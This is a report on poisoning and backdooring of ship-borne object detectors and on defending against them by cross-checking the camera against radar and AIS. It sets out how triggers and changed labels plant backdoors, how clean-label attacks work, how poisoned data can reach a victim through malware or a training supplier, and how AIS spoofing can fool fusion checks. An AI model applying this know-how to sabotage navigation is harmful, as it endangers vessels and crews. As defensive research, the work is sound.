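# Detecting poisoned vision models by cross-checking a second sensor

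## What the sensors report and what it means for them to disagree

A ship's camera films a buoy, the vision model labels it a tanker, and the ship's radar shows something small in the same place. At least one of the two, the model or the radar, is wrong. If the model is wrong because someone corrupted its training data, an attack known as poisoning, the radar offers a chance to notice. Cross-checking is appealing because a poisoned model gives little sign of trouble on its own. A wrong label has the same format as a right one and may have just as high a confidence score.

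Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) give the buoy example in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, which presents a system that compares data from cameras, radar and ships' own radio messages. They tested the system against other attacks but not against poisoning, and they present the claim that it would catch the mislabelled buoy as an inference.

### What a detector outputs

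The vision model in the example is a detector, which names and locates each object in a picture, whereas a simple image classifier gives the whole picture one label. Chakrabarty (2026), in *YOLO26*, notes that a detector does both tasks at once. Walter and colleagues used YOLOv8, from the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists the outputs for each candidate object as a box (two coordinates, a width and a height), a confidence score, and a probability for each class. The software keeps the most probable class and discards duplicate boxes. The crew sees something like "tanker, 0.9" beside a rectangle on the screen.

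A detector learns all this from labelled images. People draw a box around each object in thousands of pictures and write down what it is. During training the model makes its own guess for each picture, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between guess and annotation into a number. In the scheme that *YOLO for Knowledge Extraction from Vehicle Images* (2025) describes, the loss has three parts:

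total loss = penalty for the wrong class + penalty for a badly placed box + penalty for misjudging whether an object is there

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the total down. (The details vary by version. YOLOv8 has no separate third term, and its confidence score is the probability of the winning class.) The formula refers only to the annotations, not to the actual objects, so if enough pictures of buoys are labelled "tanker", training rewards the model for answering "tanker".

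Class and box are also separate outputs, which YOLOv8 computes in separate branches, so a model can draw an accurate box around a buoy and still give it the wrong class. A high confidence score doesn't rule out this error, because the score reflects how well the image fits what the model learned, and a poisoned model has learned incorrect associations.

### What the camera, radar, AIS and LiDAR measure

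A camera records visible light as a flat grid of pixels. It is the best of the four sensors at showing what kind of thing an object is, because it captures colour, texture and outline. It does not directly record distance, because a small object nearby and a large one far off can fill the same number of pixels. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ship sensors, lists the usual problems for cameras as rain, snow, haze, low light and glare.

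Marine radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Together they produce a map of echoes seen from above, which doesn't show colours or identify objects. Liu and colleagues describe two common types. S-band radar, at 2–4 GHz, copes better with bad weather and can separate objects 10 to 30 metres apart in range. X-band radar, at 8–12 GHz, can separate objects 1 to 15 metres apart in range and is better at picking out small craft and buoys, but rain and snow weaken it. Both also pick up echoes from waves, known as sea clutter. An echo's strength and its extent on the screen carry some information about an object's size, though how much is disputed.

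AIS, the Automatic Identification System, carries information that a ship broadcasts about itself by radio, rather than a measurement of the object. According to the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center, the class of unit with the fuller set of messages sends position, speed and course every 2 to 10 seconds under way and every 3 minutes at anchor. Every 6 minutes it also sends the ship's name, dimensions and a two-digit type code, in which a first digit of 8 means a tanker. So AIS is the only one of the four that directly reports whether something is a tanker and how long it is. But its accuracy depends on whoever supplies the information, and a vessel with its transmitter off is absent from AIS, as is a buoy without one. A "tanker" on camera with no AIS message is therefore odd, but it is not proof of anything.

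LiDAR works roughly like radar, but it uses laser light instead of radio and picks up much finer detail. It returns a three-dimensional cloud of points, with distances accurate to about 2 centimetres. This would show the shape of a nearby buoy clearly, but buoys are usually too far away. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, put the effective range of LiDAR at 100 to 200 metres in most cases, while the ships that matter to a navigator are often several nautical miles away. LiDAR is useful for berthing and on cars, and most of the research on combining it with cameras comes from work on cars.

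### Poisoning, run-time attacks and spoofing

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which somebody controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Training on this data damages the model itself, and every copy of the model carries the damage until someone retrains or replaces that copy.

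A run-time attack alters the model's input without changing the model itself. The attacker works out which change will cause a wrong answer, then might paint a patch on a hull or change pixels between the camera and the computer. The attack can work even if the training data is clean, because it exploits weaknesses that ordinary training leaves in the model.

Some attacks look like both poisoning and run-time attacks. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it requires the attacker to control both the training data and the later input. Walter and colleagues describe a version of the buoy example in which the attacker first plants a backdoor and then fixes to the buoy a trigger that resembles an oil tanker. Someone on deck could mistake that trigger for the painted patch of a run-time attack,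 but it works because the model learned to respond to it from poisoned data, and a model trained on clean data would not have learned that response.

The third possibility is spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a false signal to the sensor. The models may be working properly, since they interpret the false signal correctly. Wright (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, mentions false echoes on a radar screen, AIS data that misstate a ship's identity or position, and counterfeit GPS signals that could run a vessel aground. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering robots and vehicles, divides attacks on perception in much the same way, into adversarial, backdoor and sensor attacks.

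The difference between a poisoned camera model and a spoofed radar matters for a cross-check because it determines which sensor to believe. The radar is right when the camera model is poisoned, and the camera is right when the radar is spoofed, but the disagreement can look the same in both cases.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Two sensors can only disagree about an object once something has decided that they are both reporting the same one. The report of one object by one sensor is a contact, and the pairing of contacts is association. The NavEYE system shows how this works for AIS and radar. It takes the differences between two contacts in latitude, longitude, speed and course, and combines them into one number:

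D = √(Δᵀ S⁻¹ Δ)

Here Δ is the list of four differences and S holds the typical squared error of each, so a difference counts for less where the measurements are rough. The system rules out pairs whose D exceeds a threshold, then picks the one-to-one matching with the smallest total D. To include the camera, it compares bearing and distance. Ships on nearly the same bearing are hard to match because the system can easily pair one ship's picture with another ship's echo.

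The reports can then conflict in three ways. In the simplest, one sensor reports a contact and the other reports nothing. A false echo on the radar causes this, and so does a run-time attack that makes the camera model report a ship on empty water. A report of an object that is not there is called a false contact. Fog causes the same mismatch without an attacker, by hiding a real ship from the camera.

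The two sensors may also detect the same object but place it in different positions. The cause is often an ordinary fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy. Some displacements cause no visible disagreement. In a driving example from *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025), an attacker moves a pedestrian further from the car in the LiDAR data, and the false position still lines up with the camera image because a flat image contains so little information about depth.

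The buoy is a third case, a wrong label. The camera and the radar both detect a real object and agree on where it is, but they differ on what kind of object it is. If the system checks only whether the radar detects something there, the buoy's echo will count as support for the tanker label. A system that catches false contacts may therefore still miss wrong labels.

The radar does not output labels such as "tanker", so it cannot directly contradict one. Someone has to add the assumption that a tanker is large and should return a large echo. The check then compares the expected echo with the actual one.

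Older work on situation awareness had already named these distinctions. *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) separates uncertainty about whether an object exists, about its attributes (such as position) and about its type. It also lists uncertainty about which object a sensor is observing, which is the association problem.

One kind of disagreement can turn into another. Suppose a system estimates distance from apparent size and uses the label to determine the object's real size. A buoy 3 metres wide at 300 metres fills the same angle as a 200-metre tanker at 20 kilometres, so a system that mislabelled the buoy as a tanker would place it 20 kilometres away. Association would then fail, and the wrong label would appear to the crew as two missing contacts, a tanker with no echo and an echo with no picture.

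### Cross-check and fusion network

The word "fusion" often covers two different ways to use a second sensor. A cross-check interprets each sensor's data separately and then compares the results. A fusion network is a single trained model that takes in data from several sensors and produces one result.

```
Cross-check
  camera --> camera model --> "tanker"       --+


+--> compare --> conflict
  radar  --> radar model  --> "small object" --+

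Fusion network
  camera --+
           +--> one trained network --> "tanker"
  radar  --+
```

In the upper arrangement, the conflict can be detected because the two sensors produce separate, complete answers. In the lower one, the network combines the evidence internally. It may give the radar enough weight to output "buoy", or it may have learned in training that the camera identifies objects more reliably and give the echo almost no weight. Either way, it outputs a single label that doesn't show that the evidence conflicted. An attacker can also poison the data used to train this network.

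The usual classification of fusion methods does not quite match this distinction. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by how early the data streams meet: early fusion joins raw inputs or low-level features, mid-level fusion joins features after some separate processing, and late fusion keeps the streams apart until near the end. Late fusion is the closest to a cross-check and sometimes is one, but the late-fusion model in their own tests joins camera and radar features inside a single network and never produces two finished answers to compare. A system can also produce both answers and then average them, which discards the disagreement, whereas a cross-check keeps both answers and uses the difference between them.

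Walter and colleagues hold that cross-checks make poisoning much harder, because an attacker who has corrupted one sensor's model still has to deceive the others. Zhou and colleagues, who disturbed the inputs of five camera-radar networks, found evidence for the opposite view, that adding a sensor often gives no protection. A third view is that people should check the data and the model for poison before deployment rather than wait for the sensors to disagree at sea.

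The choice between them depends on three questions. Can radar tell a buoy from a tanker reliably enough to justify overruling the vision model's label? Can a single attack or fault make both sensor channels fail? When the alarm goes off, what can the crew conclude about the cause, and how many false alarms must they tolerate in exchange?

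## How corrupted training data makes a detector mislabel objects

A poisoned detector may fail to report a buoy, which the radar's echo would expose, or it may label the buoy as a tanker, which is harder to catch. A model with either fault can still pass its usual tests.

### The training objective of a backdoored model

A backdoor attack can leave the training procedure alone and change only the annotated pictures. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, describe this formally. The attacker picks out a small part of the data to alter. In that part, the attacker adds a trigger to each picture x, which makes it x′, and replaces its true annotation y with a false one, y′. The victim then trains on everything together, which amounts to minimising

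total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean pictures + Σ L(f(x′), y′) over the poisoned pictures

Here f(x) is the model's output for picture x, and L is the loss. The poisoning rate is the share of pictures in the second sum. The attacker needs no access to the loss formula or the model's design, because the victim's training reduces both sums.

Both sums can be low at once because the trigger separates the two groups of pictures. Suppose the data contain 1,000 ordinary buoy pictures labelled "buoy" and 100 pictures of buoys with a coloured patch on the buoy, labelled "tanker". A model that answers "tanker" when there is a patch and "buoy" when there isn't fits all 1,100 labels. It gives the same answers as a clean model on ordinary pictures. An ordinary test set contains only ordinary pictures with true labels, so it measures only the first sum.

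Without a trigger, the two sums pull against each other. Suppose that a share q of the buoy pictures have the label "tanker" and that nothing in the pictures distinguishes them from the rest. With the logarithmic loss that most detectors use for classes, or a close relative of it, the average loss from giving "tanker" a probability p is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probability the model gives a label matches how often that label appears on similar pictures. If 10% of buoy pictures are falsely labelled "tanker", the model does best by giving "tanker" a probability of 0.1, so it still answers "buoy", a little less confidently. The answer changes to "tanker" only when more than half of the labels are false, though large networks can also memorise individual pictures, so real results differ from this. If the falsely labelled pictures carry a trigger patch,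 the model can give "tanker" a probability near 1 when the patch is present and near 0 when it is absent. A backdoor can therefore work with a much smaller share of the data.

### Changed labels, triggers and clean-label poisoning

Changing labels without adding a trigger is the crudest kind of poisoning, and ordinary testing can reveal it. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) note in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that arbitrarily swapped labels are easy to detect because the model does badly on the validation set, the pictures that developers hold back to check it. This test works only if those pictures are labelled correctly. If the attacker has falsified their labels in the same way, the test counts the model's wrong answers as right.

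It also helps to score each class separately. *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection* (Lee and Lee, 2023) used ship data with 177,698 annotated objects, of which 3,657 were buoys. A detector that got every buoy wrong would lose only about 2% on a score that counts all objects together, but its score for buoys alone would fall to zero.

A trigger combined with changed labels passes ordinary testing, as the two sums show. Someone inspecting the training data might still find it, because each poisoned picture has both a foreign patch and a false label. Some versions remove one of these clues. Walter and colleagues mention a 2022 attack whose trigger is a combination of object types that already appear together in some pictures, so the attacker changes only the labels.

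Clean-label poisoning instead alters images and leaves their labels correct. It exploits the fact that a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and classifies pictures with similar features alike. In Lee and Lee's example, the attacker slightly alters a picture of a dog so that its features resemble those of a particular cat picture. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, so the annotator correctly labels it "dog". Training then teaches the model to associate those features with "dog", so it labels the cat picture "dog" as well.

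Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since the model still does well on nearly everything except the chosen target. Checking the labels would not help either, because they are correct. The poisoned share of the data can be tiny, and Walter and colleagues cite work on image classifiers where it was less than 0.1%. In this basic form, the method is narrower than a backdoor because it targets particular pictures. It also depends on the attacker predicting the features that the victim's network will compute.

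*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 clean-label method that places triggers in the background of training pictures and leaves all the annotations unchanged. The model learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object, so it later overlooks objects that have the trigger on them.

### Wrong classes, invented objects, vanished objects and altered boxes

The label is the only thing an attacker can make an image classifier get wrong. A detector's annotations also contain a box for each object, and a picture may have dozens of annotated objects or none. An attacker can falsify the labels, the boxes, or which objects are annotated.

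*ODPure* (2026), which presents a method for removing backdoors from detectors, sorts the effects of these backdoors into three types. In a misclassification, the model draws an accurate box around an object but gives it the wrong class, as with the buoy labelled a tanker. In a disappearance, the model fails to report an object that is present. In a generation attack, it reports an object where there is none, creating a false contact.

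Dunnett and colleagues point out that most detectors treat "background" as one more class. Making an object disappear is therefore a kind of misclassification, in which the model classifies the object as background.

A fourth possibility is altering the box, though there is less evidence for this. Luo and colleagues set the width and height of the boxes in their poisoned annotations to zero, but they did so to make objects vanish rather than appear in the wrong place. If a ship's system estimates distance from apparent size, a box of the wrong size would make the object's estimated position disagree with radar.

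In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) carried out the first broad set of tests. They poisoned two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using two collections of everyday photographs, and chose "person" as the class that the trigger should produce or remove. They also took models poisoned on one collection and trained them further on clean pictures from another, as a developer might do with a downloaded model.

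| Effect of the trigger | Pictures poisoned | Attack success rate | After further training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a person | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Changes the class of a nearby object | 30% | 59–88% | about 18% |
| Changes the class of every object in the picture | 30% | 47–76% | about 14% |
| Makes a person vanish | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

Performance on ordinary pictures fell by less than 10%. The detector also gave its false answers high confidence scores. Objects whose class had changed had an average score above 0.86, and nonexistent people scored above 0.95, so a crew could not have screened out these errors by ignoring low-scoring detections.

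Inventing an object was easiest because the model only had to recognise the trigger. To change a class, the trigger has to outweigh the features of a real object. This may also explain why wrong labels survived further training poorly, though Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the two collections, which do not define their classes in the same way. After that training, the trigger still turned 38% of cars into people but only 5% of televisions, a class that in one collection also included computers and monitors. Wrong labels such as the buoy were therefore possible but less likely to survive further training than false contacts.

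When Chan and colleagues tested clean models on images with the same triggers, fewer than 5% of the objects vanished, so the attack's success can't be explained mainly by the patch covering part of the object. The attack was weaker for a rare class. When they tried to make sheep disappear instead of people, they could poison only 1% of the images, and the success rate was 37%. Buoys are also rare in ship data, so an attacker might have the same difficulty hiding them.

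At about the same time, Luo and colleagues tried to make detectors miss objects of any class. They poisoned 5% of COCO, a standard collection of photographs, with a patch covering 1% of each chosen object's box. They measured the result in mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, misplaces them or reports false ones. Poisoning lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 37.4 to 36.9 on ordinary pictures and from 35.2 to 10.6 on pictures containing the patch. Two other detectors gave similar results.

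A half-point loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is unlikely to raise suspicion. The false annotations were also easy to mistake for carelessness, since human annotators often miss objects in crowded pictures. Raising the poisoning rate made the attack stronger but further reduced accuracy on clean pictures, so an attacker has to choose between a stronger attack and one that is harder to notice. Luo and colleagues also printed the patch, stuck it on objects including a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them. The poisoned detector missed the objects with the patch but found the others.

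### What newer tests changed

Dunnett and colleagues found that the 2022 results overstated how often the attacks succeeded because of how the researchers had counted successes. An attack meant to cause a wrong label counted as successful if the model reported the false class on the triggered object, even if it also reported the correct class. Many detectors remove duplicate boxes only within a class, so one object can keep both a "tanker" box and a "buoy" box.

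They therefore added a second measure, the share of triggered objects that the model still reports under their true class. When they ran the method of Chan and colleagues on COCO with three detectors, the false class appeared on more than 99% of triggered objects, and the true class remained on 45% to 76%. In those cases the camera model reported both classes for the same object, so a crew could have noticed the contradiction without radar.

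The evidence for Luo and colleagues' vanishing attack had a related problem, because mean average precision also falls when a model produces duplicate or misplaced boxes. A low score therefore does not prove that objects disappeared. Dunnett and colleagues counted the disappearances directly and found rates of 29% and 44% on two detectors, but 98% on a third, DINO. The clean-label method with background triggers made 32% to 38% of objects vanish, or 55% to 80% when the trigger's size varied during training.

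Simply poisoning more data did not fix this. Two of the detectors went on producing double labels even when the researchers poisoned every picture that they could. Dunnett and colleagues then gave the attacker more power, namely control over the training itself, and changed the objective to

total loss = ordinary detection loss + λ × penalty for reporting the true class of a triggered object

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more confident of the true class, so training suppresses the true label. On COCO, this reduced the share of triggered objects that kept their true label to 2–3%, while at least 97% still received the false label. The attacker poisoned half of the pictures and had to run the training or tamper with it, which requires much more control than adding some files to a data set.

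The YOLO family, which both the Plymouth group and Lee and Lee used for ships, was an exception. On pictures of traffic signs with the trigger in a fixed position, Chan and colleagues' older method made YOLOv5 produce the false class on 97% of signs, and the true class remained on only 3%. The attack worked by changing the data alone, and the added penalty made it slightly less effective. The double labels therefore give no reason to expect that a poisoned YOLO model on a ship would be detectable from its output.

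Real objects were harder to attack than edited pictures. When Dunnett and colleagues tested the same YOLOv5 attack on photographs of physical signs with real triggers on them, the false class appeared on 82% and the true class remained on 22%. Attacks on other detectors also worked less well on physical signs in most tests, including those with the new method. A success rate from edited images is therefore likely to be too high for a trigger fixed to a buoy, although it is hard to estimate the difference from tests on traffic signs.

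Other recent work has made triggers more flexible. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an earlier attack, AnywhereDoor, in which a single trigger can make the detector either mislabel an object or miss it, wherever the trigger appears in the image. This would help an attacker at sea, who would have little control over where the trigger falls in the camera's view.

Attacks can also affect a whole scene. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes Detector Collapse, an attack in which a single backdoor makes the detector mislabel some objects, miss others and report ones that don't exist, all at once. A ship's camera would be useless while the trigger was in view, but its detections would also conflict with radar on many contacts, which would be much easier to notice than one wrong label among twenty correct ones.

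In their survey, Li and colleagues highlight poison in shared components. Many newer vision systems start from the same pre-trained encoder, the part of a network that turns pictures into features. A backdoor in that encoder can pass into every system built on it, so two ships with separately trained detectors could have the same fault.

### Poisoned ship detectors

In the most realistic maritime test, Walter and colleagues examined the software of Bauza, an uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth operates with the Royal Navy. They used RED-AI, a checklist they developed for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's agreement to find its weaknesses. An operator on shore normally controls Bauza. If the connection drops, a program takes over and relies on a YOLOv8 detector that processes images from the front camera. The program continues the mission unless the detector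 finds any object, in which case it stops the vessel and waits for the operator.

The team added a multicoloured trigger to pictures of vessels in the stored training data and relabelled those vessels as a new class, also called "trigger", which the program did not treat as an obstacle. They altered the validation pictures too, so that the usual checks would not reveal the attack. A large vessel controlled by a poisoned model would be dangerous in a busy port, so for high-risk tests they used a much smaller boat with the same software and kept manual control of the throttle.

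At sea, the boat behaved normally until the trigger came into the camera's view. The model then immediately misclassified the vessel carrying the trigger, even from far away, and the boat ran into that vessel.

Sunlight had a large effect, and the model recognised the trigger most steadily when the light came from behind the travelling boat. Salt on the camera housing and drops of water weakened the attack, but also the detector's ordinary performance. Larger and more conspicuous patches worked from further away than small or camouflaged ones, so the most effective triggers were also the easiest for a person to notice. Walter and colleagues describe these effects but leave measuring them to later work. The trial shows that a backdoor can work in real light and water, but it does not establish how often the attack would succeed.

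This case also differs from the buoy example. The detector assigned the wrong class, but the effect was that the steering program ignored the vessel as if it had disappeared. Mislabelling a buoy as a tanker would have changed nothing, since the boat stopped for every recognised object. The error here would have been fairly easy to catch with radar, because an echo from the ignored vessel would have conflicted with the program's output about whether anything was there at all. The trial did not test this because the program used only camera images.

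The evidence on clean-label poisoning of ship detectors comes only from image sets. Lee and Lee imagined pirates who publish a poisoned data set and wait for the developer of a collision-avoidance system to train on it. The system would then mistake the pirates' boat for a ferry. Lee and Lee tested this idea by training a YOLOv5 detector on a mix of clean and poisoned images.

The detector appeared to work well, with a mean average precision of 85.8 under a lenient standard for box position and 99.2% of its "boat" reports correct. But it misclassified the target in all 168 frames of one video. In another video of 528 frames, it misclassified none and missed the object in two frames.

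This all-or-nothing pattern would fit an attack aimed at particular scenes. The pattern also means the 168 errors are not 168 separate successes, because frames from one video are nearly identical. In the pirate scenario, the attackers film the approach beforehand and later return to a similar place. Different light or a different angle might prevent a match, and the experiment did not include a new approach at sea. Lee and Lee describe the conditions as limited.

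In *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*, Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025) report a similar attack on YOLOv5 using pictures from the Singapore Maritime Dataset. They altered the parts of each picture that mattered most to a network's decision. They report that the poisoned detector labeled 36.1% of rafts as boats, and that accuracy on rafts fell from 88.6% to 64.3%.

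These figures deserve little weight. The study's list of classes in the data set doesn't include "raft", and elsewhere the study says that the model mistook boats for "plaques". The share of rafts called boats and the share classified correctly add up to slightly more than 100%. Many of the study's scores for ordinary detection are also nearly the same as those of Lee and Lee, so it is doubtful as independent confirmation. Even if the figures are right, ordinary testing would catch the attack, because a fall of 24 percentage points in one class is hard to miss when developers look at classes separately.

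### Getting a victim to train on the data

All these attacks require the victim to use something the attacker has altered. In a study for the Swedish armed forces, researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency poisoned training images so that a model classed certain tanks as cars, according to the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. The attack worked as long as the saboteur knew roughly what type of machine-learning system the victim had. The magazine gives no success rate and mentions no field trial of the attack.

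Björn Pelzer, one of the researchers, told Elektroniktidningen that the big question was how to get an opponent to use the poisoned data. Anyone can upload pictures to the large public collections online, but a navy might not download them, keep the altered ones and train the expected type of model. The researchers saw few signs that anyone was using such attacks, but feared that this would change as AI systems spread.

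Bauza's developers had collected and labelled their own data, which Walter and colleagues considered a protection against sabotage by outside annotators. The Plymouth group instead used malicious software, delivered on a USB device, to change the files after the developers had stored them. This assumed that the data were in a common format and all in one place. An attacker using this method does not have to persuade anyone to adopt a data set, but does have to get past the developer's ordinary computer security.

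Outsourcing training creates another risk. Dunnett and colleagues note that developers often rent cloud services for training or start from a model somebody else has trained. A dishonest supplier could control the training objective as well as the data, and so use the stronger attack that removes the true label. Further training by the customer might not undo the attack. When the researchers retrained their poisoned traffic-sign models on 50 or 100 clean examples, the trigger still made the models miss more than 40% of signs in most cases.

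## The case for cross-checking the camera against radar and AIS

An operator can seldom rule out a backdoor in a camera model, because ordinary tests miss it and further training may leave it in place. A cross-check doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. If a poisoned model labels a buoy "tanker", the cross-check compares that label with the radar echo and the AIS messages, which come from other equipment.

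Walter and colleagues built a system on this principle and call the approach Data Fusion Cyber Resilience. Their earlier work on the uncrewed vessel Bauza had shown why it was needed. A boat running a backdoored model had hit another vessel, and they noted that the software had no defences against adversarial attacks and no second type of sensor to fall back on.

### What an attacker would have to falsify

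A ship's crew look out of the window, watch the radar, AIS and electronic chart, and listen to the radio. Software that uses only a camera has a small part of that information. Walter and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first work out which attacks their system could face, then add data sources that would make those attacks harder.

Poisoning the camera model can make it label the buoy as a tanker. To pass the buoy off as a tanker on every channel, the attacker also needs an AIS message announcing a tanker at the same position and a radar echo large enough for one.

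AIS messages are unsecured, and Walter and colleagues rank faking them among the simplest attacks to develop and test. They assume faking a convincing radar signature is very hard, because a physical decoy would have to be about as big as the tanker. If an attacker poisons the camera model and sends false AIS messages, the defence depends entirely on the radar and on how well software can judge size from an echo.

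The approach also covers more kinds of attack than most defences do. Compressing an image can remove small malicious changes to its pixels, but it is useless against a false AIS message. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on examples of attacks, helps mainly against similar attacks, and in the Plymouth tests it slightly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary scenes. A cross-check examines the model's answers without changing the model, so it can still work after the model has given a wrong answer, as a defence against undiscovered poison must. Walter and colleagues aim to make attacks not worth carrying out, and don't promise a system that nobody can hack.

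Independent work at sea supports the general idea of checking one sensor against another. Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, used radar to check a ship's position measurements. Their method extracts the shoreline from the radar picture and matches it to the electronic chart. On data from sea tests with simulated spoofing added, it detected and isolated the false position measurements in good time. Radar suits this task because it measures positions directly, but it can't directly measure an object's class.

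### Three detectors and a common map

The Plymouth system has one detector each for the camera, the radar and AIS. All three are YOLOv8 nano models. Walter and colleagues hand-labelled recordings that Bauza made in Plymouth Sound between 2022 and 2024, then fine-tuned the models on them. The detectors work on pictures of the instrument displays rather than on raw radar or radio signals, which affects how independent the three channels are.

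The system then has to decide which contacts belong together. Radar and AIS positions both fit on a map seen from above, but the camera looks across the water from the side. To convert between these views, the system uses a homography, a 3 × 3 table of numbers H that maps points on one flat surface to points on another:

p′ = Hp

Here p is a point on the radar map, written as (x, y, 1). We get the corresponding point in the camera picture, p′, after we divide its three coordinates by the last one. The method works because both views show the same nearly flat sea. Four known pairs of points are enough to calculate H.

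The conversion is much better at bearing than at distance. On flat water, a point appears below the horizon by roughly

focal length in pixels × camera height ÷ distance

With a camera 3 metres above the water and a focal length of 2,000 pixels (illustrative values), an object 300 metres away appears 20 pixels below the horizon and an object 3 kilometres away appears 2 pixels below it. An error of one pixel could place the farther object anywhere from 2 to 6 kilometres away. A tilt of about 0.03 degrees would cause that error, and a boat pitches by far more than that.

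Walter and colleagues allow for such errors by treating each converted position as the centre of a two-dimensional bell curve, so a small mismatch counts less against a pair than a large one. They also mention a cruder alternative that divides each view into sectors and matches the sectors.

### Three checks and one score

After matching the contacts, the system applies three checks. The multisensor check tests whether a contact appears on every sensor that should pick it up. For example, a ship that broadcasts AIS messages within radar range should also produce an echo, and a missing echo counts against the contact. The formal rules require both the class and the box to match "sufficiently" across the detectors, but don't define that word. The position check tests whether the contact's location is plausible, given where the other sensors place it.

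The third check, which Walter and colleagues call metadata validation, compares the ship's length and width in the AIS message with the size of the radar contact. They added it after finding that a false AIS message placed over a real buoy could fool a simple fusion system. The message reported a large ship and the buoy produced a radar echo in the same place, so the two sensors seemed to agree. The check is meant to catch the mismatch between a large ship's reported dimensions and a buoy's echo.

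A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two groups, makes this comparison. It learns a set of weights w and an offset b from pairs of contacts that people have already marked as plausible (y = +1) or anomalous (y = −1), by minimising

½‖w‖² + c Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term favours a wide gap between the two groups, and the second penalises pairs that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. For a new pair with measurements x, the sign of w·x + b assigns it to one of the two groups.

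Suppose the learned rule is "radar size minus half the AIS length". A ship with an AIS length of 200 metres and a radar size of 180 metres scores +80 and passes. A 5-metre buoy with the same AIS length scores −95 and fails. But an AIS length of 5 metres with a radar size of 200 metres scores +197.5 and passes, although the mismatch is just as bad. A single straight boundary can catch only one direction of error unless the developer also supplies something like the difference between the two sizes. One direction would be enough to catch a buoy with a tanker's AIS length.

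Each check then raises or lowers the confidence score that the detector gave the contact:

C(k) = C(k−1) ± δ(k), kept between 0 and 1

C(0) is the detector's own score, and δ(k) is the adjustment for check k. The system adds δ(k) if the check passes and subtracts it if the check fails. Developers choose the adjustments and can make some failures lower the score more than others. Walter and colleagues give 0.3 as an example value. The system shows the remote operator the new score and turns the boxes of well-matched contacts green, but it blocks nothing and leaves the decision to the operator.

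### What the four experiments measured

Walter and colleagues compared the adjusted scores with the same detectors' scores without the checks. They measured mean squared loss, the average of (score − truth)², where truth is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. A lower loss is better, and a false contact with a score of 0.7 has a loss of 0.49.

| Test | Scenes | Detectors alone | With the three checks | Other defences |
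|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300 | 0.171 | 0.121 | none tested |
| Altered pixels | 100 | 0.499 | 0.323 | JPEG compression 0.195, added noise 0.499 |
| Patch in the camera image | not stated | 0.254 | 0.000 | adversarial training 0.199 |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 100 | 0.513 | 0.000 | none tested |
| Three false signals | 100 | 0.645 | 0.514 | none tested |
| Five false signals | 100 | 0.622 | 0.444 | none tested |

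The improvement without an attack is weak evidence for cross-checking, because every contact in that test was real and any rule that raised scores would have reduced the loss. The average score rose from about 0.62 to 0.75, and adding 0.13 to every score without checking anything would have had much the same effect. The checks also lowered the scores of some real contacts. The errors covered a range of 0.77, so at least one real contact must have scored below 0.23 after the adjustment. Walter and colleagues expect the adjusted score to stay closer to the original in quiet waters because there is less to compare. A lone buoy without AIS would be one example.

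In the second test, the attack altered pixels so that the AIS and radar detectors reported contacts that did not exist. An evolutionary algorithm produced 50 candidate alterations at a time, kept those that most increased the detectors' confidence, and varied them for up to 500 rounds. It needed no access to the detectors' internals. The checks lowered the false contacts' average score only from 0.69 to 0.54. One likely reason is that the attack targeted two channels at once, so a false AIS contact and a false radar contact could support each other.

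JPEG compression, a much simpler defence, brought the average down to 0.33, which was better than the cross-check did against this attack. Walter and colleagues object that compression's results varied more from scene to scene, that it can erase small distant objects such as buoys, and that attackers can design alterations to survive it. These are good reasons not to rely on compression alone.

The third test attacked only the camera detector. The researchers used the detector's gradients, which show how each pixel affects its confidence, to adjust a patch in ten steps until the detector reported an object that wasn't there. The average false contact scored 0.50 without the checks and zero with them. The researchers don't report the number of scenes, but their p-value of 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ is about what their statistical test gives for 98 pairs of scores when every pair favours the system. Adversarial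 training on 197 further patches helped only a little.

The complete success is easy to explain. If each failed check lowers a contact's score by 0.3, a contact that starts at 0.5 falls to zero after failing two. The false contact had neither a radar echo nor an AIS message, and Walter and colleagues attribute much of the result to the absence of both.

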